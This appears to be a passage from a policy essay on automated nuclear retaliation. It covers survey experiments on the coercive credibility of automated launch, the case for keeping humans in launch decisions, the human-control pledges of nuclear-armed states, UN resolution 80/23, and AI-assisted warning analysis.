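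They object to relying on surviving forces because many Americans would die in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either if it failed to deter the attack, because the enemy's missiles would already be in flight. It could at most destroy weapons that the enemy had held back. Mobile missiles and submarines can do much to guarantee a response without handing the decision to software. O’Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

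### The same credibility used for coercion

A threat that nobody can withdraw is useful to an aggressor as well. Strategists compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, since the computer won't factor in that nuclear war would be suicidal unless somebody programs it to.

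Nuclear threats have rarely helped aggressors. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Sceptics conclude that such threats fail because nobody believes a leader would risk destruction for territory, but automation might make the threats more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three British samples. Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people carry out the threat in the usual way, while in the other, Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence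 has confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

The researchers asked how likely an accidental launch was, how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it. The table shows how answers differed between the automated version and the other one.

| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
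|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | About 9 points higher |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The text for this sample explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence for the later samples because a real system might include an override. Its removal may explain why the second sample's willingness to back down did not change significantly.

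The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were more willing to back down from the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to one. Each politician read both versions, in random order, while each citizen read only one. Showing people both versions gets more information from a small sample, but it lets them notice what has changed and perhaps guess what the researchers expect. The nine-point difference is only ten or eleven of the 117 politicians, so the result should be repeated with another sample before anybody relies on it.

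The survey told people that the machine was on, and a real government would have to guess. In a later article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state would publish the program, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses, and that a state could gain the benefit by bluffing. But the target doesn't need to be certain. Let v be the chance that the machine is really on, m the chance that it would launch, and h the chance that a human leader would. The target then puts the overall risk at

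vm + (1 − v)h

Suppose the target of a threat believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a human would launch (h) and a 90 per cent chance that a machine would (m). If the target thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the machine exists, the risk of a launch, as the target sees it, rises from 10 to 26 per cent. But a leader has strong reason to keep a hidden off switch, and a target who suspects one will put m much lower.

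If both sides automate retaliation, neither can back down, and a false alarm on either side could lead each machine to respond to the other. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose such systems even though they found that the systems provide leverage. They describe the effects as modest because most people in their samples did not change their minds.

### Would a machine that made no errors be fit to launch?

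A system that recognised every real attack and never reported a false one would remove most objections to automatic launch, but not all.

A nuclear launch is irreversible whether a machine or a president orders it, so the objection to automatic retaliation has to concern the minutes before launch. As long as a person must decide, new information can still change the decision. The enemy's leaders might call to say that a mutinous crew had fired the missile, and offer to help find the rest. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that leaving a way out weakens the threat, which may be true before an attack, but after one the threat has already failed and automation only takes away a choice. A government that automates retaliation would therefore make an attack less likely but leave itself worse off if one happened. The earlier formula suggests that the reduction in likelihood is small for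 a country with secure submarines.

A launch system also can't learn from results. A year without nuclear war could mean that the machine deterred an attack or that nobody planned one. If the machine did launch, there might be nobody left to correct it. Presidents have no experience of nuclear war either, but that doesn't favour the machine, and without such experience even a perfect system could never be shown to be perfect. Suppose that the risk of a deliberate attack is one in 1,000 per year, that automation would halve it, and that an accidental launch would be as bad as an attack. Automation would then be worthwhile only if it added an accident risk below one in 2,000 per year. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 6,000 years without an accident to show that the risk was that low.

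Even perfect detection would not settle whether to retaliate, because people disagree about whether a strike would do any good once the enemy's missiles have landed. One president might believe that retaliation would stop a second wave or keep a promise to allies, while another might think that killing millions of civilians who had no say in the attack would achieve nothing.

Lowther and McGiffin reasonably reply that the president would make the choice in advance, so the values would still come from a person. This meets Goldfarb and Lindsay's condition for automating a task, as long as the president can specify beforehand which response should follow which event. Choosing in advance works for a massive attack on cities, but less well for a single missile that hits a remote radar station or an attack by an enemy whose government collapses an hour later. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a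 Nuclear War, but Humans Might* maintains that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. In a sense that would be true even of an automatic system, because somebody has to switch it on, but the decision might be years old when the missiles are launched, and the president who made it might have left office.

Finally, somebody should have to answer for a decision of this size. On Simpson and Müller's account of responsibility, the leader who activated the system would be to blame, along with those who built and approved it, so using a machine need not leave a gap in responsibility. Accountability also matters before a launch, because people who know they will have to answer for millions of deaths look hard for reasons to doubt a warning, as American officers did in 1979 and Petrov did in 1983. In the deterrence argument, the same reluctance is a defect. The two sides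 disagree about whether hesitation is more likely to prevent a mistaken war or to invite an attack. The record includes several false alarms and no surprise nuclear attack. If deterrence explains the absence of attacks, as supporters of automation may say, it worked while people kept the final decision.

### What seven governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, though their wording varies a good deal, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet lists nothing from Israel or North Korea.

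| State | What it promises or supports | What this applies to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| France | "Human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | The same, and "human political control" at all times | The same, and the weapons themselves |
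| China | "Human control", with people ultimately responsible | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and all relevant weapon systems |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | The field of nuclear weapons |
| India | "Human control" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | "Meaningful human control" | Decisions on nuclear use |

France, Britain and the United States agreed on a common formula in 2022. China made its promise about the decision in a joint statement by Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024. Pakistan says it supports the principle of human control and urges others to adopt it, which is a little less than a promise about its own weapons. But it also endorsed a 2024 conference document that repeats the Western formula. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that such decisions "will" remain under human control. In October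 its delegate said only that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Russia's statement is the vaguest. In an unofficial English machine translation of its 2026 report under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia promises strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in a journal article published in January that Russia had made no such pledge. Russia has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

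The wording of American policy has changed slightly, but possibly in important ways. In 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's statement of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but no longer mentions all critical actions. One person somewhere in the process of informing the president could satisfy the literal wording. However, the administration did not present the statement as a change of policy, and the fact sheet treats it as a reaffirmation.

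In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes is about the human actions needed to carry out a decision, and does not mention how the president reaches one. AI Frontiers nevertheless summarises the section as a call for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

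Perimeter left the last decision to an officer, which kept a human in the loop and would probably satisfy India's promise. It would fit badly with Russia's promise of oversight at the highest level, because it was built for use when nobody at that level was left. Adopting Lowther and McGiffin's system would break the American pledge on any ordinary reading, but a government that wanted the system could argue that a president who approved the responses in advance had exercised human control.

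### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is broader than a promise about the decision alone because it covers whole systems, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

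The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted against. China is not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

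France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a text close to their own formula. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution rather than to human control. It describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it asks governments to explain publicly how they apply human control, which they may consider secret. But the vote suggests that they prefer promises they can word and interpret themselves. At a meeting a year later, 75 countries that support a ban on nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals fully under human control, as ETV Bharat reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

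### The information behind the decision

In a hypothetical crisis, software merges satellite and radar readings and reports a 99.9 per cent chance of an attack. A language model summarises the past week's intelligence, and another program ranks the possible responses and leaves out those it rates as too slow. The president has six minutes, reads one page and chooses the top option. This meets every promise about the decision itself, because a person makes it and other people carry it out. The American, French and British wording also requires people to be involved in informing the president, but an officer who read the summary and passed it on might be enough.

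The United States already uses AI in this work, at least in a general sense. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the association's director, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to" his command's mission and help it interpret large streams of data. The commander did not say whether any of this AI-assisted analysis reaches a president during an alert.

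In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that governments have not specified which actions people must control. Some may take "human control" to mean that a person must approve an action, others that a person can stop it. The term "command, control and communications" has no common meaning either. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and making decisions. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording about such systems but apply it to different machines.

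Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to work out what human oversight requires for each function and to identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. Safety standards, reliability tests and oversight bodies would then support these principles. Setting requirements for each function seems the right level of detail. A government could state that software may flag a suspected launch but that officers must see each sensor's data separately, or that no program may remove an option from the president's list. Such rules could also include Shanahan's proposal to disclose any use of generative AI in nuclear assessments and the independent reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

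Schwartz and Horowitz propose a legally binding ban on automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They admit that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but think a formal promise would make a breach more damaging to the state that commits it. They also suggest threatening sanctions against any state caught building an automated launch system, and strengthening forces that could survive a first strike, so that fewer governments feel they need such a system.

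A ban on automatic launch would be easier to agree on than rules about information, since few governments say they want automatic launch, but it wouldn't change the president's one-page summary. Rules for the summary are harder to negotiate because they would require governments to reveal something about how they detect attacks, so Su and colleagues suggest starting with small, achievable steps. Governments could start with domestic rules requiring that a president be told which parts of a warning came from a machine, since these don't need a rival's consent or outside verification.
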